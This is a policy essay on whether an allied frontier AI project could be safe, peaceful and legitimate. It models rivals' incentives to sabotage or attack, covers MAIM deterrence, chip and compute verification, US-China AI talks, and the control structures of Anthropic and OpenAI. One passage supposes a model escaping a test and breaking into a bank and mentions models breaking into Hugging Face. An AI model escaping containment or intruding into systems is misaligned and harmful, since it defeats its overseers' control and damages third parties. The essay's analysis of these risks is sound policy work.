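Belfield argues that a project well ahead of its rivals can be careful. The race model partly supports him. Merging several projects leaves fewer competitors, and a large enough lead lets the winner choose full safety.

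The first difficulty is that the lead may be too short. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so Anthropic's six-week delay would use between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an international agreement. They disagree largely about how long alignment research will take, which nobody can verify in advance. A government can at least ask a leading project how much of its lead it is prepared to give up, and for what.

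The second difficulty is that rivals respond. In the model, each team's capability is fixed, so a team that is far behind cannot catch up. But a state outside a dominant bloc can buy more chips, steal a model or divert scientists from other work. Supporters of racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a country that stays ahead may end up in a faster and more dangerous contest. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also involves competing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

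A dominant bloc may also make losing worse for those outside it. Suppose an alliance doubles its lead from 0.3 to 0.6, but the excluded rival now expects to lose the whole prize instead of half. The leader's safety level was 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and is now 0.6 / 1 = 0.6, so the larger lead has not improved safety. If the rival could also respond by expanding its own project or, at worst, attacking the leader's, the alliance might have made everyone less safe.

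Belfield's argument therefore holds only if the project visibly uses its lead for safety work and outsiders can accept that lead. A leading project could commit to a fixed delay before each new model, let its rivals' representatives confirm that it had waited, and guarantee those rivals access to some of the benefits. Belfield's plan leaves agreements with adversaries until its last phase, after the allied project has absorbed the remaining projects. By then a rival may have spent years building a competing project, so the alliance would do better to offer terms at the start, when they could still affect whether the rival decides to race.

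## Could a rival state be convinced that the project is peaceful?

A state that expects to lose the AI race might try to stop the leader by sabotaging its data centres or, at worst, by going to war. Belfield's peaceful criterion concerns this danger. Good intentions do not remove it, because researchers who want only to cure diseases may still make their country much stronger, and a rival has to consider what a later government would do with that strength.

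### Why a rival might act before the project succeeds

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that could foresee the outcome should usually prefer to divide the stakes without fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) offers explanations for why they sometimes fight anyway. One is that each government has private information about its own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem, in which both governments would accept a bargain today, but one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows how large, rapid shifts in power can cause war this way even when neither side is mistaken about the other.

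Before 1914, German generals expected Russia to complete a major rearmament programme by about 1917, and some of them preferred to fight before then. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. But Russia could not have reassured those generals by promising how it would behave once it was stronger.

Suppose two states divide something worth one unit in every period, and each values a unit next period at 0.9 of a unit now. The whole stream is then worth 10 units (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...). If they fight, the winner takes the stream, but each side loses 0.1 units per period because of the war. A state's strength is its chance of winning.

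1. A rival that fights now, with a strength of 0.5, expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a period, worth 4.0 in total.
2. If it waits, the project succeeds and its strength falls to 0.2. Fighting would then bring it 0.1 a period, worth 1.0, and the stronger state has no reason to offer it more than that.
3. The most it can get by waiting is the whole unit this period plus 0.9 × 1.0 afterwards, or 1.9.

The rival therefore fights. The other state would gladly promise it a larger share later, but nothing would make it keep the promise.

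Now suppose an agreement that the rival can check limits the fall to 0.45. Fighting later would be worth 3.5, so waiting can yield 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, which beats 4.0. In general, waiting can be worthwhile if

1 + δ(q − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ (p − c)/(1 − δ)

where *p* is the rival's strength now, *q* its strength later, *c* the cost of war and δ the discount. With these numbers, *q* must be at least 0.433.

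The state with the project must still let the rival have at least 0.85 of this period's unit to make waiting worth 4.0, the same as fighting, and the state may refuse to give up that much. The rival must also be nearly certain that the limit will hold. If there is a chance *x* that the rival's strength will fall to 0.2 after all, waiting yields at most 4.15 − 2.25*x*, so fighting is better once *x* exceeds about 7%.

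A slower project gives a rival less reason to attack. If the rival's strength fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in five equal steps, one each period, it could be better off waiting than fighting at every step, provided the other state kept making large concessions. The rival is also less likely to fight if war would do it more damage. If that damage exceeded 0.4 a period, the rival would not fight even to prevent a sudden fall to 0.2. Nuclear war would surely do more damage than that, so sabotage is the more likely danger between nuclear powers, though it could escalate.

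Transparency reassures a rival only if the truth is reassuring. If the rival expects the project to cause a fall to 0.2, but the fall will actually be to 0.45, accurate information is enough to reassure it. If the fall really will be to 0.2, accurate information confirms the rival's fears, and the host has to accept limits on what it can do with the project to reassure the rival.

### Would allies make a surprise attack harder?

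Belfield argues that a country would find it harder to use an allied project for a surprise attack, because it would have to hide its preparations from its partners or persuade them to take part. He also thinks the project could reassure a rival by sharing redacted risk assessments.

If each of five partner governments had an independent 30% chance of exposing a plot, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one would expose it. But partners can expose only what they can see. If American forces ran a copy of the model on their own classified network, a British engineer at the project's main data centre would know nothing about it. The argument is much stronger if partners can read the logs of military use or hold some of the keys that unlock the model.

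Redacted assessments have a similar weakness, since a suspicious reader will assume that the worst parts were redacted. The project could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full text and let the rival's officials pick a few passages to read in a secure room. They would learn more from those passages than from ones the project had chosen.

An alliance can also look like encirclement, the word German leaders used before 1914 for the understandings among Britain, France and Russia. Even if the members see their partnership as defensive, a planner in Beijing would see several rich countries pooling their chips and scientists while denying China advanced chips. If a merged project would reduce China's strength to 0.1 instead of 0.2, the extra witnesses might not make up for the larger shift in power. Belfield's claim is therefore more convincing about surprise attack than about war in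 general.

An inspector cannot certify a general-purpose AI system as civilian, because the same model can serve both civilian and military purposes. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, which is about 3% to 5% uranium-235 in fuel for most nuclear power stations and typically about 90% in a bomb. There is no equivalent measurement for AI. The US defence department already uses commercial frontier models, so a claim that an American-led project was purely civilian would not be believable.

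The host could make narrower claims instead. It might declare that no AI system can launch a nuclear weapon, that the armed forces use less than a stated share of the project's compute, or that the forces must wait a year before using a new model. A rival could check the claim about compute with the methods for monitoring chips, if they mature. Checking the others would require seeing military software and procedures, which states rarely show to foreigners.

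### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states could deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that tried. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals' options range from spying and covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. The three thought the major powers were already in this position, and advised building data centres away from cities to limit the harm from a strike.

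A rival that is confident it can stop the project next year has less reason to attack this year, which eases the commitment problem. Disabling a data centre also does far less damage than a war.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that states can see their rivals' progress clearly enough, or be sure that sabotage would do more than delay it. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI project may become dangerous gradually and out of sight, with copies of its model stored in several places. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the forbidden steps would have to come early enough to leave rivals time to respond. States would then have to threaten to attack projects that were not yet dangerous.

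The threat of sabotage also conflicts with good security. Defences that stop spies from stealing a model would stop many saboteurs too, so a government that relied on MAIM would want its rival's project to stay vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. A company seems less likely to leave holes in its network so that China can get in, especially as criminals could use them too.

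Mistakes are the greater worry. In the earlier example of a fairly good check, about two alarms in three were false, so a state that bombed a data centre in response to an alarm would probably be making a mistake. Some implicit threat of sabotage will exist whatever governments agree to, because states already have the means. Verification could make that threat less dangerous by giving a rival a way to resolve its suspicions before acting on them.

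Another answer to the commitment problem is for both sides to stop, which would prevent the shift in power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 outside a monitored site. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 such chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms and support each country's own efforts to check on the other.

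This would remove much of a rival's reason to strike first, but it would require the most from the leading country. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that the political will does not exist. Their compute limit is also far below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much compute as the limit would allow.

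### What Cold War inspectors could check

American and Soviet officials faced a milder version of the same problem and solved parts of it. The table covers two treaties and an experiment.

| Precedent | What it verified | How | What it left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Both sides had destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Exchanged data, watched the destruction, made short-notice visits, monitored factory gates | The warheads, which the owner could remove and keep |
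| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | The explosive power of one nuclear test in each country | Visiting scientists measured the shock wave close to the explosion and compared seismic records | The design and purpose of the device |
| START I, 1991 | Numbers of long-range missiles and bombers, and limits on the warheads each missile carried | Exchanged data, inspected bases, shared measurements from missile test flights | Warheads in storage |

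Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to tell a banned missile from a permitted one without studying either closely. At Votkinsk, a Soviet factory assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, but its first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years and could X-ray part of a missile in its canister as it left. Soviet inspectors did similar monitoring in Utah. Negotiators had found a place that every new missile had to pass and a measurement limited to checking whether it was banned. For AI, the equivalent places are the few factories that make advanced chips and the cables that connect those chips in data centres.

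START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, let a missile's owners cover its warheads before inspectors looked at the front of the missile. The inspectors counted the covered objects and learned almost nothing about their design. A sealed computer that outputs only "pass" or "fail" would let inspectors check an AI model with similar secrecy, though they can trust a cloth cover more easily than a computer.

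American and Soviet scientists carried out the Joint Verification Experiment before their governments had settled the verification rules it was meant to support. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada, and a month later Americans measured one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans placed a cable in a hole near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

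This is the most useful precedent for AI, because the equipment for checking chips is also unproven and each side would suspect a device that only the other had tested. American and Chinese engineers could test power meters and network taps in two ordinary data centres, one in each country, that run publicly available models. One team would hide training runs and the other would look for them. Neither government would have to reveal a frontier model or promise to limit anything.

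A third country could host the first trial of verification instruments. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes that Australia, which has 160 data centres and no frontier models, fund verification research and let scientists test instruments in working facilities. Australia has relevant experience from the comprehensive nuclear test ban. In 1996 it took the treaty's stalled text to the UN General Assembly, and it now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities. Australia has no AI laboratory of its own to favour, but the Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing is unlikely to regard an American ally as neutral.

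The precedents are less reassuring about what happens after inspectors find a violation. The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Both countries had enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any plausible amount of cheating, so they could safely argue for years. A state that feared losing power quickly and permanently to an AI project would need to resolve the dispute much sooner.

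### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the Geneva meeting as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* is more critical of the American side, and faults the use of generalists without technical capacity or authority over frontier models.

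At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue, China's foreign ministry confirmed (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). In September they met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They signed no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

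The incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might think the break-in was deliberate. A prompt warning, backed by logs, would make the innocent explanation easier to believe. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expects the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

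Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not take major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account records Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but mentions no agreement on military decisions (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

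Such an agreement could reduce the risk that a machine starts a war by mistake. It would be hard to verify, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is technically involved, and outsiders have no agreed test for what counts as "major". It would also do little about the commitment problem, since a much better weapon shifts the balance of power whether or not a person approves its use. In the same interview, Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but Beijing sees that lead as the danger.

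Even willing leaders might struggle to carry out an agreement. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the officials who understand frontier models lack power and those with power cannot evaluate them. It expects the talks to take at least one to two years and to produce several modest arrangements, probably starting with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own precautions and shares selected warnings and testing methods with the other.

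These steps require little trust. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would go further. She wants the two countries to agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, that would oblige both to slow specified work. She aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying is the better choice.

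### The joint expert paper and the Manchester Compact

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published a paper by twelve researchers, including American and Chinese scholars. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how to turn broad goals into claims that somebody can check, then discuss three complementary approaches:

- Oversight-based verification relies on people and institutions, as audits, interviews and inspections do.
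- Proof-based verification relies on mathematical or cryptographic evidence, such as a certificate showing which model produced an answer.
- Infrastructure-based verification relies on the hardware and buildings, where chip records and power meters belong.

A rival would probably want all three, since each can catch things that the others miss. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need further research and testing with public authorities and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust, as the scientists did for nuclear tests in 1988. The paper doesn't bind either government, but it gives officials a shared vocabulary and a list of things to try.

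On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact". *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers report risks and incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage risks; and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

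A G20 compact would look less like encirclement than an agreement among American allies would, because China and the United States both belong to the G20. Getting both countries to accept binding rules will be difficult. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The third guardrail could still be valuable to a rival if the rival chose some of the independent experts. But none of the four guardrails explicitly limits what armed forces may do with AI, so a country could respect the whole compact and still build a project that its rivals had good reason to fear.

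## What would make the project legitimate, and can that be checked?

Even if a frontier AI project guarded its models, tested them carefully and reassured its rivals, people could still object that nobody had consulted them. Belfield takes this objection seriously because, after a certain stage, one company or country would be making decisions that could affect all of humanity. He defines legitimacy as a combination of public acceptance, shared benefits and, possibly, democratic consent.

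### Being accepted and deserving it

In Belfield's wording, the process "can be and is" widely accepted. Political theorists distinguish sociological legitimacy, which is whether people do accept a project, from normative legitimacy, which is whether they would have good reason to accept it if they knew the facts. A pollster can measure sociological legitimacy, but normative legitimacy is a moral question.

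A project can be popular without being legitimate, or the reverse. If 80% of the public supports a project that has hidden a failed safety test, their support is based on a mistaken belief about its safety. Another project might follow a law passed after open debate, publish its test results and still be unpopular because it raises electricity bills. Similarly, few people like tax offices, but most agree that they have a right to collect taxes.

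Governments have practical reasons to care both whether the project has public support and whether it deserves that support. An unpopular project may face strikes and lawsuits, and the next government may cancel it. If a project is popular but doesn't deserve to be, it may lose its support suddenly when the facts come out, perhaps after its partners have come to depend on the project.

A frontier AI company needs legitimacy beyond its customers and investors because its work could harm people who are neither. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it filed to sell shares to the public. A bakery can sell a new loaf without the nation's permission because customers who dislike it can shop elsewhere, but people can't avoid these risks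 by declining to buy a share or a subscription.

### A standard for global institutions

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, proposed a standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for states without a world electorate to hold them to account. Demanding global democracy would condemn all such bodies. The consent of states alone seemed too weak a test, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often cannot afford to refuse. Their standard combines several requirements:

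- Democratic states consent to the institution and continue to do so.
- It does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that feasible alternatives would not.
- Its conduct roughly matches its stated rules and goals.
- It gives outsiders enough reliable information to judge all this and to challenge its goals.

Buchanan and Keohane meant this to be less demanding than justice. An institution can be unfair in some respects and still deserve support.

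For a frontier AI project, continuing consent means that a partner's parliament can approve money and staff at the start and withdraw them later. The human rights requirement would rule out a project that helped a government track its critics. Auditors could check whether the project follows its rules by comparing the promised release procedure with records of actual releases. A fully classified project would fail the standard because it would give outsiders too little information.

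The comparison with alternatives is the hardest to apply, because people disagree about what would happen without the project. If the alternative is a careless race between companies, even a mediocre joint project may be an improvement. If governments could instead agree that everybody should slow down, the same project might make things worse.

### Participation, procedure and results

People may accept a decision because they took part in it or because it serves them well. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, called these government by the people and government for the people. Vivien Schmidt later added a third reason, the quality of the procedure, such as whether officials follow known rules, give reasons and hear complaints.

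Participation in a frontier AI project could mean that elected legislatures vote on whether to build it and on what terms, then vote again as its systems become more capable. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports part of this idea, arguing that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. Yet under OpenAI's plan, developers would still decide whether to release each model, and so whether the risk was worth taking. A government centre would have to test the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline.

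A democratically elected government can still make a decision through a poor procedure. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend two models is an example, because officials had published no standard for it. A short written explanation would have made the same decision easier to accept.

At the start, a project's legitimacy has to depend mostly on participation and procedure, because a government deciding whether to join cannot use future results as evidence, and later benefits would not make up for an irreversible disaster. Results can still win over people who had no say. If the project's systems cured a common cancer, many would forgive it for having consulted them badly. Results become more useful as evidence when the partners decide whether to renew the project.

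### What can be checked

Much of the evidence about legitimacy is in laws, contracts and company charters, so it is easier to obtain than evidence about secret training runs.

| Evidence | What a verifier can establish | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Whether a legislature authorised the project, with what limits and until when | Whether legislators understood what they were approving |
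| Removal of leaders | Who can dismiss them, by what vote and how quickly | Whether anyone would do it in a crisis |
| Voting rules | Who votes, on what, and with what weight | Whether the weights are fair |
| Courts and legislatures | Whether judges and committees can see secret records and order changes | Whether they are independent enough |
| Published decisions | Whether the project gives reasons, and how much it redacts | Whether the reasons are good |
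| Benefit-sharing terms | Who receives what, by when, and who can enforce it | Whether the shares are fair |
| Representative polling | How many people in each country accept the project | Whether they know enough for their answers to count as consent |

A verifier should test these arrangements as well as read about them. A legislative committee could request a classified test result and record how long the project took to supply it. If it took eight months, the committee's legal right of access would be little help in a dispute about a release planned for next week.

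### What polls can add

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Opinion may have changed since, but a project that assumed public support then would have been taking a considerable risk.

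Foreign opinion also matters. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. An American project would therefore start at a disadvantage with foreign publics, even if American voters approved of it.

A random sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, but the wording of the question can change the result by much more. "Should our country build safe AI before its rivals do?" and "Should a company build a system that it may be unable to control?" could describe the same project and produce opposite majorities. The project's supporters and critics should therefore agree on the questions in advance, and somebody independent should publish all the answers.

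Polls also ask people about things they may never have considered. A citizens' assembly can help, because its randomly chosen members hear experts and debate the issue before they vote. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. An assembly on frontier AI could consider a specific proposal, including who would control the project and what it would share. Its verdict would be advisory, since nobody elected its members, but it would be better evidence of informed consent than an ordinary poll.

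### Sharing the benefits

A binding term specifies the recipients, the amount and the date, and lets someone sue or withhold payment if the project breaks it. Nobody can enforce a claim like "Our technology will benefit everyone". Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a working example of binding terms. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European nations founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite system. Members invested capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In return they received service, a return on their investment, free access to inventions and technical data, and a share of contracts if their companies were competitive on price and quality.

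Intelsat also barred price discrimination, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in developing countries too, where they would otherwise have been much higher. That made the arrangement less attractive to the rich members, who largely stopped supporting it, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A benefit-sharing rule lasts only as long as the members who can change it want to keep it.

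A frontier AI project could promise partner countries the same models on the same day at the same price, and a fixed share of its computing capacity. Invoices and usage records would show whether it had kept the promise. The partners would also have to check that they were getting the same version of each model, because a carelessly worded contract could let the project supply a weaker one under the same name.

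These terms reward countries that join and pay. The F-35 fighter programme, which Belfield considers a relevant model for an allied AI project, has membership tiers that reflect financial contributions and affect which members get access first. That may be fair among partners, but it offers nothing to countries too poor to contribute. To meet Belfield's requirement that benefits spread broadly, a project would need some terms for outsiders. Under one existing proposal, the windfall clause, companies would commit in advance to give away a rising share of any extraordinarily large profits. Economists could check whether the companies had paid.

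### A case: who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to consider more than profit. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that it must balance their financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over a failure to strike that balance, so members of the public who are harmed cannot. Anthropic conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone but shareholders.

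Anthropic's remedy was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with seats for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that, in the original design, the trust chose one of five directors and would gradually gain the power to choose a majority. It can now choose four of seven. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it added a special share for the founders.

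| Shares | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Class T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the other three directors |
| Class A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, at most 49.9% in total |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
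| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |

The two special shares give their holders power but no money. Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the filing Lichtenberg quotes. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. If at least four founders agree, they decide how to cast the Class F votes, so people who own about 6% of Anthropic can control most shareholder decisions. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes split the same way as the public's Class A shares. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

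Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. The trustees cannot forbid the release, because the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can ask the four directors they elected to stop it, and replace any who refuse. A majority of the board could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This could work over several weeks, but might be too slow to stop a release planned for the next day. It is also unclear whether the decision would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement that it should.

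The founders might also resist the trust. They cannot use the Class F share to dismiss the trust's directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A government assessing this structure would want to know exactly what vote that requires. If most employees own shares that a delayed release would make less valuable, they may not be neutral.

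Formal powers also depend on people using them. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), reports that a director appointed by the trust resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not filled the seat by 7 October. For about five months, therefore, the trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats, not the majority its formal powers allowed, and the chief executive could break a tie. Buchanan and Keohane's requirement that conduct match the stated rules is useful here because a verifier who read only the company's charter would have missed the vacancy.

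In early October neither the agreement that governs the trust nor a separate voting agreement was public, so loops could only guess how somebody might dissolve the trust. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. A regulator should ask for both documents in full, with any amendments.

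Anthropic's structure is good evidence that impatient investors cannot easily force the company to put profit before caution, but much weaker evidence of public consent. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their own successors. One trustee, Ben Bernanke, used to head the US central bank, and defenders of the trust could fairly point out that central bankers also make important decisions without facing voters. But an elected president nominated Bernanke for that job, elected senators confirmed him, and Congress could have changed the bank's mandate, while no elected body has comparable authority over the trust.

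Anthropic is more generous about benefits than most companies, though it has kept control over them. It put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* expects the company to be valued at $1.5 trillion, which would make that stake worth about $75 billion. According to Bilanz, the fund could donate to charities or support Anthropic's mission in other ways. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. These gifts could become some of the largest in history, but a country that lost jobs to Claude would have no right to any of the money.

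### How OpenAI differs

OpenAI's commercial company is also a public benefit corporation. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. That power appears in a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, so an elected official has a written commitment to enforce. Anthropic's trust has no such direct power over releases.

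In other respects OpenAI's overseers are less separate from the business than Anthropic's. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and the foundation's wealth depends on the company's success, while Anthropic's trust has no economic stake in the company it oversees. OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap by keeping the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the commercial board. In ordinary cases, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

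OpenAI has also shown how a legal power can fail in practice. Its board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had caused the dismissal. Whatever directors' reasons for removing a leader, a verifier cannot assume that their undisputed right to do so will make the decision last if staff can leave and investors can withhold money.

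### Whose consent counts?

Shareholders have the simplest claim, because their money is at risk and company law already gives them votes. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked existing shareholders to approve the founders' special voting rights before the IPO. Shareholder approval can settle how investors share power among themselves, but it cannot authorise the company to endanger people who own no shares.

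Citizens of the host state have a broader claim. The project operates under their laws, uses their electricity and may change their jobs and politics. They can also elect a government that regulates the project or shuts it down. OpenAI's proposal relies mainly on their consent, and describes the United States as particularly well placed to shape the rules for the rest of the world.

Allied countries may supply money, chips and scientists to the project and come to depend on it, but their citizens cannot vote in the host country. Their parliaments can consent for them, provided each parliament can refuse. Combining everyone into one electorate would be a poor substitute. If 60% of 340 million Americans supported a project and only 30% of 40 million Canadians did, about 57% of the combined population would be in favour, even though most Canadians opposed it.

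The broadest view of legitimacy is that everyone affected by the project should have a say in it. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, argued in 2007 that this principle, taken seriously, would give virtually everybody a vote on virtually everything. That seems absurd for a local bus route, but less so for frontier AI, which its own makers describe as a danger to humanity.

Foreigners can therefore object that a project's legitimacy at home gives it no authority over them. If Americans vote for a project that might release a dangerous system worldwide, a farmer in Kenya has not agreed to that risk. Democratic approval may even leave him worse off, because politicians have little reason to protect people who cannot vote for them. Buchanan and Keohane recognised this weakness in democratic states.

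The usual objection to requiring universal consent is that it would give every state a veto. If each of the UN's 193 members had only a 1% chance of refusing, and they decided independently, the chance that all would agree would be about 14%. In practice, some would refuse to win concessions. Poland's parliament once allowed a single member to block its business, and foreign powers bribed members to do so. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one parliament passed any laws. A veto would also protect whatever was already happening. If every state had to approve an agreement to slow AI down, a single state could block it while companies continued developing AI.

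The reply is convincing as an argument against giving foreigners a veto over everything, but it does not show that they have no claims. The host can give them lesser rights, such as warnings about serious incidents, a place to complain, written answers, access to some of the benefits and compensation for harm. A foreign government could check whether it had received each of these. Offering only these rights is harder to justify when the project imposes greater risks. A serious risk of human extinction might require much broader consent than a risk of fraud or unemployment.

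Non-democratic states are the most awkward case. If only democracies' consent counts, 1.4 billion Chinese people have no representative in the decision, and the Chinese government will see the rule as an excuse to exclude a rival. If that government's consent counts as well, its leaders speak for people who cannot remove them. Buchanan and Keohane give priority to democratic states, which is defensible as a test of whether consent represents the people. A government that also wants to avoid war would still have to negotiate with China.

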